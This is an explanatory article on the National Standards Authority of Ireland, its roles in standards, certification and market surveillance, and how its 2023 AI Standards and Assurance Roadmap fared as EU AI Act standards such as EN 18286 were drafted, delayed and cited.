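# The National Standards Authority of Ireland and its AI Standards and Assurance Roadmap

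## What NSAI does, and how a voluntary standard comes to matter in law

The National Standards Authority of Ireland (NSAI) is the state body that represents Ireland in international work on technical standards. It also sells certificates to organisations that meet standards and runs the country's measurement services. In July 2023 it published the *AI Standards & Assurance Roadmap*, which set out ten actions on artificial intelligence (AI) meant to prepare Ireland for the European Union's AI Act. One action was to seek a role for NSAI as a "notified body", an official assessor of AI systems. In the foreword, NSAI's chief executive, Geraldine Larkin, wrote that it was "strategically important for Ireland" to have a notified body of its own. Establishing whether Ireland got one by late 2026 requires distinguishing between legal roles that are easy to confuse, several of which NSAI already holds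 for other products.

The Irish parliament created NSAI through an Act of 1996, and the body opened on 14 April 1997. Under section 7 of the Law Reform Commission's revised *National Standards Authority of Ireland Act 1996*, NSAI is to draw up Irish standards and take part in international standards bodies, and also to certify that products and processes conform to standards. A 1998 amendment added the promotion of metrology, the science of measurement. NSAI answers to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, whose minister appoints its 13-member board.

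NSAI published 1,498 standards in 2025 and had more than 2,350 volunteers on its national committees, according to its *2025 Annual Report and Accounts*. It also certifies management systems, building products and vehicles, among other things. Its national measurement laboratory calibrates instruments for companies, and inspectors from its Legal Metrology Service check petrol pumps and shop scales. The NSAI group had 260 full-time-equivalent staff at the end of 2025.

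About two-thirds of NSAI's money comes from customers. Leaving out an accounting entry for future pensions, it earned €32.2 million in 2025 and received a state grant of €16.0 million. Certification fees, its main source of income, brought in €28.8 million, including €10.1 million through NSAI Inc, a subsidiary in New Hampshire. Sales of standards brought in only €2.9 million. The state's share is growing, with the grant up from €11.9 million in 2024.

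### How people agree on a standard

A technical standard is a document that sets out requirements, specifications or guidelines for a product, process or service, so that different people can make, test or provide it in the same way. Interested parties write it by consensus, which in standards work means general agreement without sustained opposition on important points. The agreement need not be unanimous.

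Some standards are purely national, such as one NSAI produced in 2025 on timber fencing for stud farms. A more contentious example is I.S. 465, which covers assessing and repairing houses built with defective concrete blocks. The public consultation on its revision drew over 640 submissions, and NSAI finished the revision in May 2026.

Three organisations set European standards. CEN covers most subjects, CENELEC covers electrical technology and ETSI covers telecommunications. Experts draft the text, national bodies collect comments, and the members of CEN or CENELEC then vote, with larger countries' votes counting for more. National bodies in 34 countries adopt the resulting standard word for word. ISO and its electrical counterpart, IEC, do the same job worldwide, but each country has one vote and adoption is optional. NSAI is the Irish member of CEN, CENELEC, ISO and IEC, and also belongs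 to ETSI. It can set up a "mirror committee" of Irish experts for each European or international committee it wants to follow, and has one for AI. These experts decide Ireland's comments and votes.

Agreements between the European and international organisations let a standard pass from one level to the next, and its title shows which bodies have issued it. In Ireland, the quality standard for makers of medical devices is called I.S. EN ISO 13485 because ISO wrote it, Europe adopted it (EN) and NSAI published it as an Irish standard (I.S.).

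### From committee text to legal presumption

Nobody has to follow a standard just because NSAI publishes it, but EU product law gives some standards legal weight, such as those for shop weighing scales.

1. The law sets "essential requirements". For scales these are in Directive 2014/31/EU, which Ireland wrote into national law through *SI No 47 of 2018 European Union (Non-Automatic Weighing Instruments) Regulations 2018*. They include limits on error. A typical new shop scale that weighs up to 15 kg in steps of 5 g may be wrong by at most 2.5 g on loads up to 2.5 kg.
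2. The European Commission asks CEN, CENELEC or ETSI for standards that turn the requirements into technical detail. The organisation can decline.
3. A committee drafts the standard and the national members vote on it. For scales the main result is EN 45501, which contains the test methods, for instance for a scale that stands on a slope or in a cold room.
4. The Commission checks the text and cites it in the EU's Official Journal. nlfnorm.cz's *EU regulations for non-automatic weighing instruments*, an online index, lists a 2016 notice of this kind for scales. A standard that has come through all these stages is a harmonised standard in the full legal sense.
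5. A scale that meets the cited standard then benefits from a "presumption of conformity". Authorities must take it to meet the essential requirements that the standard covers, unless someone shows otherwise.

The standard remains voluntary, since a maker can prove compliance another way. But a maker who does so has to build the technical case alone and persuade an assessor of it, so most makers have good reason to buy the standard.

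Courts may also have to interpret harmonised standards. James Elliott Construction built a youth centre in Dublin on stone fill supplied by Irish Asphalt, and pyrite in the stone swelled and damaged the building. Ireland's Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the EU court could interpret the European standard for such stone. The Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that it could, because a harmonised standard whose reference has been published in the Official Journal forms part of EU law.

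### Five roles, and one shop scale

Getting the scale onto a counter legally, and keeping it honest there, involves several kinds of organisation.

| Role | Task | Who does it for a shop scale in Ireland |
|---|---|---|
| Standards body | Organises the writing of standards and publishes them | NSAI |
| Certification body | Confirms in writing that a product or organisation meets a standard, often at the customer's choice | NSAI, in competition with other certifiers |
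| Notified body | Carries out the outside checks that the law requires before sale | NSAI for the final check on each scale; other notified bodies across the EU also do this work |
| Notifying authority | Designates notified bodies and monitors them | The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment |
| Market surveillance authority | Checks products on the market and enforces the law | The Legal Metrology Service, which is part of NSAI |

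Suppose an Irish firm wants to make scales. It buys the standard EN 45501 from NSAI in its role as standards body, and designs its scales to meet it. The firm may also pay NSAI, or a competitor, to certify its factory to ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management. Customers may like that certificate, but it does not by itself make the scales legal to sell.

A scale for use in trade needs an outside assessor. If the scale is electronic, a notified body usually examines the design first. Under one common procedure, "Module F", a notified body then tests every finished scale. The Irish National Accreditation Board (INAB), which assesses the competence of assessors, lists Module F checks on retail scales among NSAI's accredited work in its *Schedule of Accreditation* (2022). Accreditation alone does not make an assessor a notified body. The notifying authority, which INAB's schedule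 identifies as the enterprise department, must designate the assessor and report the designation to the Commission. NSAI is also a notified body for construction products and medical devices, although it is winding down the medical work, according to The Currency's *Uncertainty abounds for medtech sector as NSAI winds down medical device unit*.

Once the scale is on sale, it is subject to market surveillance. In December 2025 Peter Burke, the enterprise minister, signed the *European Union (Non-Automatic Weighing Instruments) (Amendment) Regulations 2025*, which made the Legal Metrology Service the authority for scales, replacing an official called the Director of Legal Metrology. The service's officers can demand access to a scale's embedded software, and they can buy samples under a cover identity and take them apart. The service has been part of NSAI since July 1999, as the Law Reform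 Commission notes. In 2025 its inspectors visited 6,031 premises and took 133 measuring instruments of all kinds out of use.

NSAI therefore fills four of the five roles for a shop scale. It cannot fill the fifth, notifying authority, because EU law bars a notifying authority from offering the assessments that notified bodies perform.

### The AI Act in brief

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, extends this approach to AI. It bans a few practices, requires openness about some others and places its most detailed product rules on "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, or is itself a product, that EU law already requires an outside body to assess, as it does for lifts and many medical devices. It is also high-risk if it serves a purpose on a list that includes hiring, marking exams, credit scoring and border control, unless it poses no significant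 risk. The provider must manage risks, document the system, make human oversight possible and complete a conformity assessment, which is a check against the Act's requirements. For most purposes on the list, the provider does this check itself. Notified bodies are needed mainly for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already need them, so the potential market for an Irish notified body is smaller than the phrase "high-risk AI" suggests.

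Standards probably matter more for AI than they do for scales. The directive on scales sets error limits in its annex, whereas the AI Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" and gives no figure, so much of the practical meaning has to come from harmonised standards. The first draft of one, prEN 18286 on quality management for AI providers, went out for public consultation in 2025, according to NSAI, but a draft gives no presumption of conformity.

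### Can one body do all this impartially?

The minister then responsible told Ireland's parliament that NSAI's work included "developing, publishing and selling standards" as well as a "comprehensive certification service" (Oireachtas, 2018). This combination creates an incentive problem. Because NSAI earns ten times as much from certificates as from standards, it has a reason to prefer standards that lead to certificates and to encourage firms to want certification. Its latest annual report opens with a customer's account of doing better in tenders after certification.

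NSAI probably couldn't do much to influence European and international standards in that direction, because outside experts do most of the drafting and NSAI is one voting member among many. It has more freedom with purely Irish standards, and the most in choosing which standards to promote to small firms. By law the minister must choose board members so that no single interest predominates, which offers a little protection against this.

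The accreditation rules deal mostly with a different risk, that a certifier will be too lenient with a paying client. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for bodies that certify management systems, requires a certifier to keep identifying threats to its impartiality, including financial ones. A certifier may not advise a client on building a system and then certify that system, and the person who decides on the certificate must not have carried out the audit. ISO/IEC 17065 has similar rules for product certification, and ISO/IEC 17020 requires inspection bodies to be impartial. Accreditation bodies such as INAB check compliance, and EU law bars them from competing with the certifiers they assess. These rules do not stop a standards body from owning a certification business, as both NSAI and Britain's BSI do.

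Scales are a harder case because, according to NSAI's *Legal Metrology Overview*, the same division both certifies traders' measuring instruments and inspects them. An inspector who finds a faulty scale in a shop may therefore have found a colleague's mistake. EU law requires market surveillance authorities to act independently and without bias, but lets each country decide how to organise them. NSAI's own supervision is not fully independent either, because the department that notifies it for scales also pays its grant. INAB's separate assessment is the main outside check on whether NSAI is competent to do the work.

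Under the AI Act, as under the existing rules for scales, a notifying authority may not do assessments itself and must have no conflict of interest with the bodies it oversees. NSAI could therefore become a notified body for AI only if Ireland made another organisation the notifying authority.

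## The 2023 roadmap: who shaped it, what it promised and what followed

The roadmap grew out of *Future Jobs Ireland*, a programme the Irish government published in March 2019 to prepare the economy for new technology. The programme proposed "Top Teams", groups of experts from different organisations who would advise on how to speed up growth in a sector and remove obstacles to it. One of them was to cover AI. In 2020 the enterprise department asked NSAI to lead it as the "Top Team on Standards in AI", according to NSAI's *AI Standards & Assurance Roadmap* (2023). The team's discussion went beyond standards to include tax reliefs and university courses.

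NSAI prepared an interim report in August 2020 to guide the group. A plenary meeting followed in May 2021, a month after the European Commission proposed the AI Act. In July 2021 the government's first national AI strategy, *AI – Here for Good*, gave the Top Team the specific task of publishing "a Standards and Assurance Roadmap for AI". The government presented the roadmap in July 2023, as The Irish Times reported in *Roadmap for ‘safe and ethical’ use of AI is published by Government* (2023). By then the Commission had formally requested European AI standards and negotiations on the AI Act were nearing their end, so NSAI built the roadmap's actions around the coming law.

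### Who took part

The Top Team held two plenary meetings and split into four working groups, on small firms and start-ups, multinationals, research, and legal and societal questions. NSAI invited the members, who worked unpaid and partly under Covid restrictions, according to NSAI's *Top Teams for Standards in Artificial Intelligence*. Each group gave NSAI a summary, and NSAI merged the summaries into two documents, the roadmap and a companion paper on the discussions. This is an ordinary way to run a consultation, but because NSAI chose the participants and wrote up the results, it is hard to tell which ideas came from the experts and which from NSAI.

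In the roadmap, NSAI described the Top Team as covering "industry, academia, civil society, the private and public sectors", but the employers of the 53 participants named in the annex suggest a different mix.

| Type of organisation | Participants | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Private firms | 23 | IBM, Huawei, Microsoft, SoapBox Labs |
| Universities and research centres | 21 | Dublin City University, the ADAPT research centre |
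| State bodies | 7 | IDA Ireland, NSAI's own medical device unit |
| Professional societies | 1 | Irish Computer Society |
| Enterprise centres | 1 | Guinness Enterprise Centre |
| Charities, campaign groups, trade unions and consumer associations | 0 | |

No charity or trade union took part. Trilateral Research, a research company, could be counted in either of the first two rows. The Competition and Consumer Protection Commission sent someone, but it is a state regulator. The Irish Computer Society comes closest to civil society, if the term is defined broadly. Large multinationals employed about two-thirds of the people from private firms, including two each from IBM and Huawei.

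In the acknowledgements at the front of the roadmap, NSAI mentions academics, multinationals, start-ups and lawyers but not civil society. A broader membership was possible, since the focus group that drew up a similar roadmap for CEN and CENELEC, published in 2020, included consumer representatives and trade unions. NSAI also reported engaging with a wide range of stakeholders, and some of the academics may well have spoken up for the public, but there is very little evidence for the claim that civil society took part.

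### What the Top Team wanted

The companion paper, NSAI's *Paper outlining the deliberations of the Top Team on Standards in AI* (2023), is short and cautiously worded. In NSAI's account, the Top Team "noted", "considered" or "recognised" things more often than it asked for them. Much of the text endorses existing policy, but it also includes some definite requests.

The group thought small firms would need free guidance and practical tools to comply with the AI Act. The guidance would explain which systems the law covers, who is responsible for what, how to work out a system's risk category and how to tackle bias. Drawing on lessons from other countries, the group also saw value in a single focal point, or one-stop shop, to advance the national AI agenda. It wanted start-ups, small firms, multinationals and public bodies to have fair access to regulatory sandboxes, in which a company develops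 and tests a new product under a regulator's supervision. Spain was then running a pilot sandbox with the Commission, and the group thought Ireland could learn from it.

Other requests went well beyond standards. The group wanted CeADAR, the national AI innovation hub at University College Dublin, to have the resources and remit to guide companies through AI projects. It saw a need for more funding to get products from prototype to market, and for training that combined technical skills with law and ethics. It favoured clear complaints procedures and routes to redress for people harmed by AI.

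Only some of this reached the roadmap. The request for guidance became three actions: a guide mapping standards to the AI Act (action 1), a guide to certification (action 4) and a tool for working out a system's risk category (action 10), but NSAI did not say that any of them would be free. The group's idea of publicising Irish success stories probably led to the catalogue of use cases in action 2.

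The ideas for sandboxes, a single focal point and complaints procedures did not become actions in the roadmap. The closest is action 7, on designating regulators early. The state has since taken up two of the ideas. IDA Ireland, the agency that attracts foreign investment, describes the proposed AI Office of Ireland as a single point of contact that would also operate a national sandbox. The Top Team can take little credit for this, because the AI Act requires every member state to name a contact point and to set up or join a sandbox. The group also had more in mind than a contact point for regulation.

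A more important mismatch is that NSAI made an Irish notified body one of the roadmap's main ambitions, yet the companion paper does not mention one. The paper is only a summary, so the group may have discussed the idea. But the published evidence suggests that the ambition came mainly from NSAI, which stood to earn fees from the new work. If so, the idea could still be a good one, but the case for it rested on NSAI's own judgement. NSAI gave no estimate of how many Irish companies would need the service.

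### The ten actions and how to measure them

Five of the actions concern standards, three concern assurance (checking that an AI system meets its requirements), and two concern both. In the table, "department" means the enterprise department and "AI supervisor" means a national authority that Ireland had not yet designated.

| No. | Action | Lead | Performance indicator | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
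| 1 | Write a guide that maps international and European standards to the AI Act | NSAI | Publication of the guide | Early 2024, depending on completion of key harmonised standards |
| 2 | Run an awareness campaign on standards, conformity assessment and certification; expand a catalogue of use cases | NSAI | Sales of AI standards in Ireland; publication of the catalogue; high-risk systems assessed by an Irish notified body as a share of the EU register | Ongoing |
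| 3 | Prepare to seek designation as a notified body for AI and to launch certification schemes | NSAI | A national conformity assessment or certification scheme in place | Before the AI Act applies |
| 4 | Write guidance on AI certification and the AI Act's processes | NSAI | Publication of a guide for industry | Before the AI Act applies |
| 5 | Maximise Irish experts' participation and influence in international AI standards | NSAI | Extent of Irish engagement | Ongoing |
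| 6 | Keep Irish stakeholders informed and build a diverse national AI committee | NSAI and department | Diverse and inclusive committee membership | Ongoing |
| 7 | Designate regulators early, set procedures for notified bodies and build expertise | Department, AI supervisor, NSAI and other authorities and notified bodies | Publication of national structures and processes | Before the AI Act applies |
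| 8 | Investigate funding, such as travel costs, for independent experts, small organisations, civil society and researchers | NSAI and department | Number of such people representing Ireland in international working groups | Ongoing |
| 9 | Tie Irish research more closely to AI standards | NSAI and department | Research proposals involving AI standards, by value and as a share of all proposals | Ongoing |
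| 10 | Develop a tool or framework for sorting AI systems into the AI Act's risk categories | AI supervisor | Publication of the tool | Before the AI Act applies |

Half of the actions have no deadline, so they cannot be judged late. Four more were due before the AI Act applied, which NSAI then projected for 2025. Only the mapping guide had something close to its own date, which depended on progress at European level.

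None of the indicators has a baseline or a numerical target. Those for actions 1, 4, 7 and 10 are the easiest to check because they depend only on whether a document exists, but this means a guide would count as a success even if nobody read it. Actions 5 and 6 are almost impossible to measure as written because NSAI did not define "extent of engagement" or a "diverse" committee. For action 8, NSAI could count the participants from its own records, but it could not tell from the count whether funding had brought them in. Action 9 would take more work because somebody would have to go through research proposals and mark those that involve AI standards.

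The indicator for action 3 is a "conformity assessment / certification scheme". Either would count, so a voluntary certificate for the way a company manages AI would satisfy it even if Ireland had no notified body for AI.

Action 2 has the weakest indicators. Sales of AI standards measure NSAI's income and, at best, buyers' interest. They don't measure use, because a firm can buy a standard and ignore it, or follow one that its consultant bought. Sales could also rise just because the law is about to take effect. Using sales as a measure is also hard to reconcile with the Top Team's wish for free guidance. The Irish edition of ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for how an organisation manages AI, costs €82 before tax for 51 pages, according to the shop listing for NSAI's *I.S. EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026). NSAI's lists of its five best-selling standards for 2024 and 2025 cover wiring,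 gas, fire safety, emergency lighting and heat pumps, but not AI. AI standards may still sell well, but they trail standards that many electricians and gas fitters need.

The other numerical indicator for action 2 is the share of high-risk AI systems on the EU register that an Irish notified body has assessed. Providers assess most of these systems themselves, so the share would stay small even if every Irish company knew the rules. Without an Irish notified body, it would be zero regardless of how good the campaign was.

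### What became of the campaign and the use cases

NSAI's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024* lists three "key actions" on the roadmap for the year: an awareness campaign, an event with the ADAPT research centre, and a more varied Irish delegation to the European committee on AI standards. A year later, NSAI described further work on AI standards without mentioning the roadmap. Neither account goes through the roadmap's ten actions one by one, so the evidence on several of them is incomplete.

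The awareness campaign went ahead. NSAI arranged a webinar for 24 November 2023 with CEN, CENELEC and Danish Standards on the coming law and the role of standards. The planned speakers came from the Commission, national standards bodies and companies, including SoapBox Labs, an Irish firm with a member on the Top Team. In February 2024 NSAI co-hosted a three-day meeting of the European AI committee in Dublin. It drew over 80 experts, according to NSAI's *Ireland hosts plenary sessions on standards development in AI*. Alongside the meeting, NSAI and ADAPT held their event on what the AI Act would mean for business, and Dara Calleary, a government minister, opened it.

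This is a reasonable amount of activity for a small standards body, but its effect is unclear. NSAI called the campaign's events "well-attended" but gave no attendance figures, and it did not report whether Irish firms understood the rules better afterwards.

The catalogue of use cases is harder to trace. NSAI promised to "continue to expand" it, which implies that some version existed by 2023, but did not include it among the key actions for 2024. In the roadmap, NSAI also pointed readers to ISO/IEC TR 24030, an international collection of AI use cases, but the promised catalogue was meant more specifically to show how standards help organisations that adopt AI.

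### What became of the guides

NSAI did not list the mapping guide among its key actions for 2024, the year it was due, and no published copy has been found. It may exist under another title or in limited circulation. NSAI has a web page that explains the AI Act and harmonised standards in general terms, but the page does not provide the mapping described in action 1.

The condition attached to the deadline gives NSAI a fair excuse. By July 2023, CEN and CENELEC had published only two of the 19 European AI standards and reports listed in the roadmap. Both were adopted from international standards, one on terminology and the other a general framework for describing machine-learning systems. No draft harmonised standard went out for consultation until 2025, so a guide finished in early 2024 would soon have needed rewriting.

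A provisional guide was possible, though, and researchers close to NSAI were already doing the preparatory work. ADAPT Centre's *Interpreting the EU AI Act for Industry* (2023) describes a project called TAIR, which was mapping the AI Act to management standards to give companies practical guidance. *An Open Knowledge Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Concepts and Requirements* (Hernandez, Golpayegani and Lewis, 2024) takes a more technical approach, using a knowledge graph, which is a network of linked entries that software can search. A legal requirement and a clause in a standard can be separate entries, with a link showing how they relate. Dave Lewis, one of the three researchers, had been on the Top Team, and in 2024 NSAI gave him an award for his long contribution to standards work.

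A knowledge graph is of little direct use to a ten-person company that wants to know which standard to buy, but it could have supplied much of the content for a plain guide. NSAI could have labelled the guide as provisional and updated it as the European standards appeared. Waiting for final standards avoided the risk of misleading companies, but left them without the guide in the years they most needed to plan.

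The certification guide in action 4 is also missing from NSAI's key actions for 2024. NSAI has produced similar guidance in other fields. It had already published self-assessment tools for management systems and information security when, in May 2025, it launched a toolkit for firms that use modern construction methods, such as building parts of houses in factories. It planned more support packages for 2026. By August 2026 NSAI listed ISO/IEC 42001 among the certifications on its website. Information about that certificate might cover part of what action 4 promised, but companies would still need guidance on the AI Act's separate procedures.

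NSAI assigned the risk assessment tool in action 10 to the single national supervisor that it expected Ireland to designate. Ireland instead spread supervision across several bodies, so the tool lost its obvious owner. IDA Ireland warns that a financial firm, a medical technology company and an employer using AI may each deal with different regulators. The AI Office of Ireland, which the state created in 2026 to coordinate the regulators, is the natural body to take over the tool. A common tool would be more useful under this arrangement than under a single supervisor, because it would make regulators less likely to classify similar systems differently.

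### Travel money and research links

NSAI had promised only to investigate travel funding with the department. International standards work involves regular meetings abroad, and a volunteer from a charity, unlike a multinational, cannot treat the travel as a business expense. NSAI reported in 2024 that its work at European level lets it monitor and promote funding for researchers who take part in standards development. This helps people who can win a European grant, but it is not the criteria-based Irish scheme mentioned as a possibility in action 8.

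Some small firms did join the Irish delegation to the European committee's meeting in November 2024, although NSAI did not explain who paid for them. The problem was still open at the end of 2025. In NSAI's *Annual Report 2025 ICT Standards Consultative Committee*, the committee that oversees Irish work on IT standards planned discussions in 2026 on support for small firms' participation, but did not specify whether that support would include money.

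NSAI's work with researchers has been steady but mostly general. In April 2024, at an event led by Knowledge Transfer Ireland, which helps businesses use public research, it spoke about the role of standards in research and presented a European code of practice on the subject. In 2025 it took part in a conference on innovation management and encouraged university researchers to contribute to early discussions of standards for 3D bioprinting, the printing of living tissue. Its strongest link in AI is with ADAPT, which NSAI's *Annual Report 2024 ICT Standards Consultative Committee* names as a key stakeholder along with other research centres.

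Action 9 was more ambitious. It aimed to get more standards work into research proposals and to persuade funders to give that work higher priority. In its accounts of this work for 2024 and 2025, NSAI gave neither the value nor the share of proposals that involved AI standards. Without those figures, nobody can tell whether the talks and events changed what researchers applied to do.

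## How Ireland takes part in writing AI standards

Actions 5 and 6, on Irish influence and a more diverse membership, built on work NSAI was already doing. Both depend on a committee called NSAI/TC 2/SC 18 (SC 18), which NSAI set up in 2018.

### NSAI's AI committee

SC 18 is one of 16 subcommittees under NSAI's committee for information and communications technology, according to NSAI's *ICT Standards Committee*. It mirrors both ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), which writes international AI standards, and CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 (JTC 21), which writes European ones, including those for the AI Act. One Irish committee for both makes sense because JTC 21 adopts some of SC 42's documents and Ireland probably has too few specialists to fill two committees.

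Taking part is still a lot of work for volunteers. NSAI is a "participating member" of SC 42, so it must vote on every formal ballot. In July 2023, SC 42's list had 56 published and planned documents, in addition to the 19 on JTC 21's list.

Anyone in Ireland with an interest in the subject can apply to NSAI to join SC 18. For most people this is the only way to take part in JTC 21, because it takes its experts mainly from national standards bodies, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. SC 18's members discuss each draft and try to agree on comments and a vote, which NSAI then submits as Ireland's position. Members can also join the international working groups that write the drafts, where they argue as individual experts and do not vote on Ireland's behalf.

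### One standard's route to Ireland

EN 18286, on quality management systems for AI providers, was the first AI Act standard to complete the process. The Commission asked for it in May 2023. JTC 21 gave the drafting to its Working Group 2, which is convened by Small Business Standards, an EU-funded association representing small firms. In autumn 2025 CEN and CENELEC sent the draft to member countries for comment, as the business journalist Prickett reported in *First standard for EU AI Act targets quality management regime*.

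This stage, the "enquiry", is a national committee's main formal chance to change the text. Anyone may comment on the draft, including people outside SC 18. The national committee decides which comments to support, and the country votes. JTC 21 must then work through the comments from every country.

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, which gave it the presumption of conformity. As with any European standard, NSAI must then adopt it as an Irish standard and withdraw any conflicting Irish standards.

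Work on unfinished standards is confidential, so outsiders cannot see what Ireland asked for during drafting. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), produced for people who follow JTC 21, directs questions about drafts to national standards bodies.

A document that starts in SC 42 takes longer to reach Ireland as a European standard because it needs approval at both the international and European levels. ISO/IEC 42001 had reached its final international draft by July 2023, but the Irish edition of the European version is dated 2026. The two levels also count votes differently.

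| | ISO and IEC | CEN and CENELEC |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of Ireland's vote | The same as any other member's | Counts once as a country and again by population |
| Votes needed to approve a standard | Two-thirds of the participating members that vote, with no more than a quarter of all votes against | 55% of the countries that vote, representing 65% of those countries' combined population |
| What NSAI must do afterwards | Nothing, as adoption is optional | Publish the standard and withdraw conflicting Irish ones |

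Germany has about 15 times as many people as Ireland, so its vote counts for about 15 times as much in the European population test. Ireland therefore has the least voting power over the standards it must adopt. It has a better chance to influence them earlier, in the working groups, where other experts may accept a good paragraph regardless of where its author lives.

### Ireland's posts in SC 42

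According to NSAI's roadmap, in 2023 an Irish expert was convenor of SC 42's Working Group 3, on trustworthiness, and NSAI provided the group's secretariat. The roadmap also lists a member of SC 18 as project editor of ISO/IEC 42001. A convenor runs the meetings and looks for agreement, the secretariat manages the documents, and an editor turns agreed comments into text. People in these posts are supposed to be neutral, so they can't just write in what Ireland wants. The posts are still worth having because the people in them influence which problems a group discusses first and how it words a compromise.

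Working Group 3 was also a good group to lead. It was responsible for 15 of the 56 documents on SC 42's list in 2023, more than the list assigned to any other working group. Its main publications by then were:

- ISO/IEC TR 24028 (2020), an overview of trustworthiness in AI
- ISO/IEC TR 24027 (2021), on bias in AI systems and in decisions made with their help
- ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 (2021), on assessing the robustness of neural networks
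- ISO/IEC TR 24368 (2022), on ethical and societal concerns
- ISO/IEC 23894 (2023), guidance on risk management
- ISO/IEC 25059 (2023), a model for describing the quality of AI systems

The four marked "TR" are technical reports, which inform readers but set no requirements. The group was also working on documents about explaining AI systems' outputs, keeping automated systems controllable and treating unwanted bias.

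It is unclear whether Ireland still leads the group. NSAI's undated committee page mentions "leadership roles" for several members of SC 18 but does not identify the posts. Convenors serve terms of up to three years, so whoever was convenor in July 2023 would have needed reappointment by about now. The editor's job was tied to a single document, ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and IEC published in December 2023.

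Leadership of this kind can also depend on very few people. NSAI's *ICTSCC Annual Report 2021* begins its account of Irish leadership in AI standards with one person, the chair of the national committee. If such a person changes jobs, a small country may not have a replacement ready.

Irish experts' work on international standards in SC 42 has given Ireland less of a head start on the AI Act than NSAI could reasonably have expected in 2023. Six of Working Group 3's documents were on JTC 21's list that year as candidates for European adoption. But the Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 did not meet the Act's requirement for a quality management system, partly because "risk" has different meanings in the standard and the law. JTC 21 had to write EN 18286 instead. The Irish experts' work still matters to companies that sell worldwide.

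### JTC 21 and the Dublin meeting

CEN and CENELEC created JTC 21 in June 2021, with Danish Standards as its secretariat. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Business Plan for JTC 21* (2022), part of its purpose was to support SC 42's work. The Commission's request of May 2023 gave it a much more specific job, covering ten subjects:

1. risk management
2. governance and quality of datasets
3. record-keeping through automatic logs
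4. transparency and information for users
5. human oversight
6. accuracy
7. robustness
8. cybersecurity
9. quality management, including monitoring of products after sale
10. conformity assessment

Irish delegations attended plenary meetings of both JTC 21 and SC 42 in 2021. NSAI reported that by 2023 Irish experts had active roles in JTC 21's working groups and had taken part in discussions of the Commission's request. In the ADAPT Centre's *Artificial Intelligence experts gather in Dublin* (2024), Dave Lewis, then ADAPT's interim director, said the centre contributed actively to both committees through NSAI. Neither NSAI nor ADAPT identified the drafts their experts worked on or any changes that resulted from their work. NSAI also named no Irish convenor or editor in JTC 21, although it named both for SC 42, which has less bearing on EU law.

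JTC 21 held its ninth plenary in Dublin from 12 to 14 February 2024. Microsoft co-hosted the meeting at Microsoft Ireland's offices in Leopardstown, as NSAI (2024) had announced beforehand. It was JTC 21's first plenary since negotiators had reached a provisional agreement on the AI Act, and committees of the European Parliament voted on the text the same week. Hosting gave Ireland no extra votes, but it probably helped Irish experts get to know their European colleagues, and it gave NSAI some standing in the committee.

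### Late standards

By late 2026 the Commission had cited a standard for only one of the ten subjects, quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents EN 18286 as the first of a larger set, but no other AI Act standard is known to have been cited in the Official Journal since. The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, was still a draft in July 2026, when the Slovenian edition listed in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026) came out.

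All the standards were originally due in April 2025. The Commission replaced its request that year and moved the deadline to August 2026, according to a timeline from the Council of the EU. EN 18286 met the new deadline but came 15 months after the original one. The standards still unfinished at the end of November 2026 were 19 months past the original deadline and three months past the new one.

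This seems to have several causes. JTC 21 started work on the request before the AI Act was final, so its experts were writing detailed rules for a law that was still changing. They also could not rely on international standards as much as they had planned. In February 2025, about a dozen EU officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together. The European Commission described this review in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

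Under the criteria for that review, a harmonised standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. These criteria are easier to meet for a shop scale, which an inspector can check with known weights, than for human oversight of a hiring system.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted an "exceptional package of measures" to speed up work on the standards. One measure was to have a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, so the plan already allowed for missing the August deadline. In July 2026 EU lawmakers amended the AI Act, including its dates, citing the delay in preparing standards as a reason in the amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex.

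The shortcut put countries like Ireland at a disadvantage because CEN and CENELEC limited the drafting group to experts already active in JTC 21. An Irish start-up or charity that joined SC 18 in late 2025, as action 6 encouraged, could still comment on drafts but could not join the group finishing them.

### Do large firms dominate?

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 about how the EU makes AI standards. It argued that the work was "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies". It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, and make the minutes and working documents public. It drew on the James Elliott case, which concerned Irish building stone, to argue that if a harmonised standard forms part of EU law, the public should be able to see who writes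 it.

The Commission defended the process in February 2026, citing a survey by JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness. The survey found that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee's experts. The Commission also argued that the work needs industry's technical knowledge and that companies are the standards' main users. Four European associations, representing small firms, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions, receive EU funding to follow JTC 21's work. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the consumer association ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning.

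These associations do take part, and Small Business Standards' leadership of Working Group 2 is more than a token role. The survey is weaker evidence because it relied on a questionnaire and the Commission gave no response rate with the result. The "independent" experts could include consultants with corporate clients, and the campaign group wanted them to disclose those clients. A headcount also counts a full-time standards specialist at a technology company the same as an academic who attends when teaching allows.

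The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026) records that she found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the finished standards properly. But she also suggested ways for the Commission to push standards bodies to be more open. Her conclusions seem about right. The claim of dominance is unproven, but the campaigners have a stronger case about secrecy, because outsiders can't test that claim without knowing whom the experts work for.

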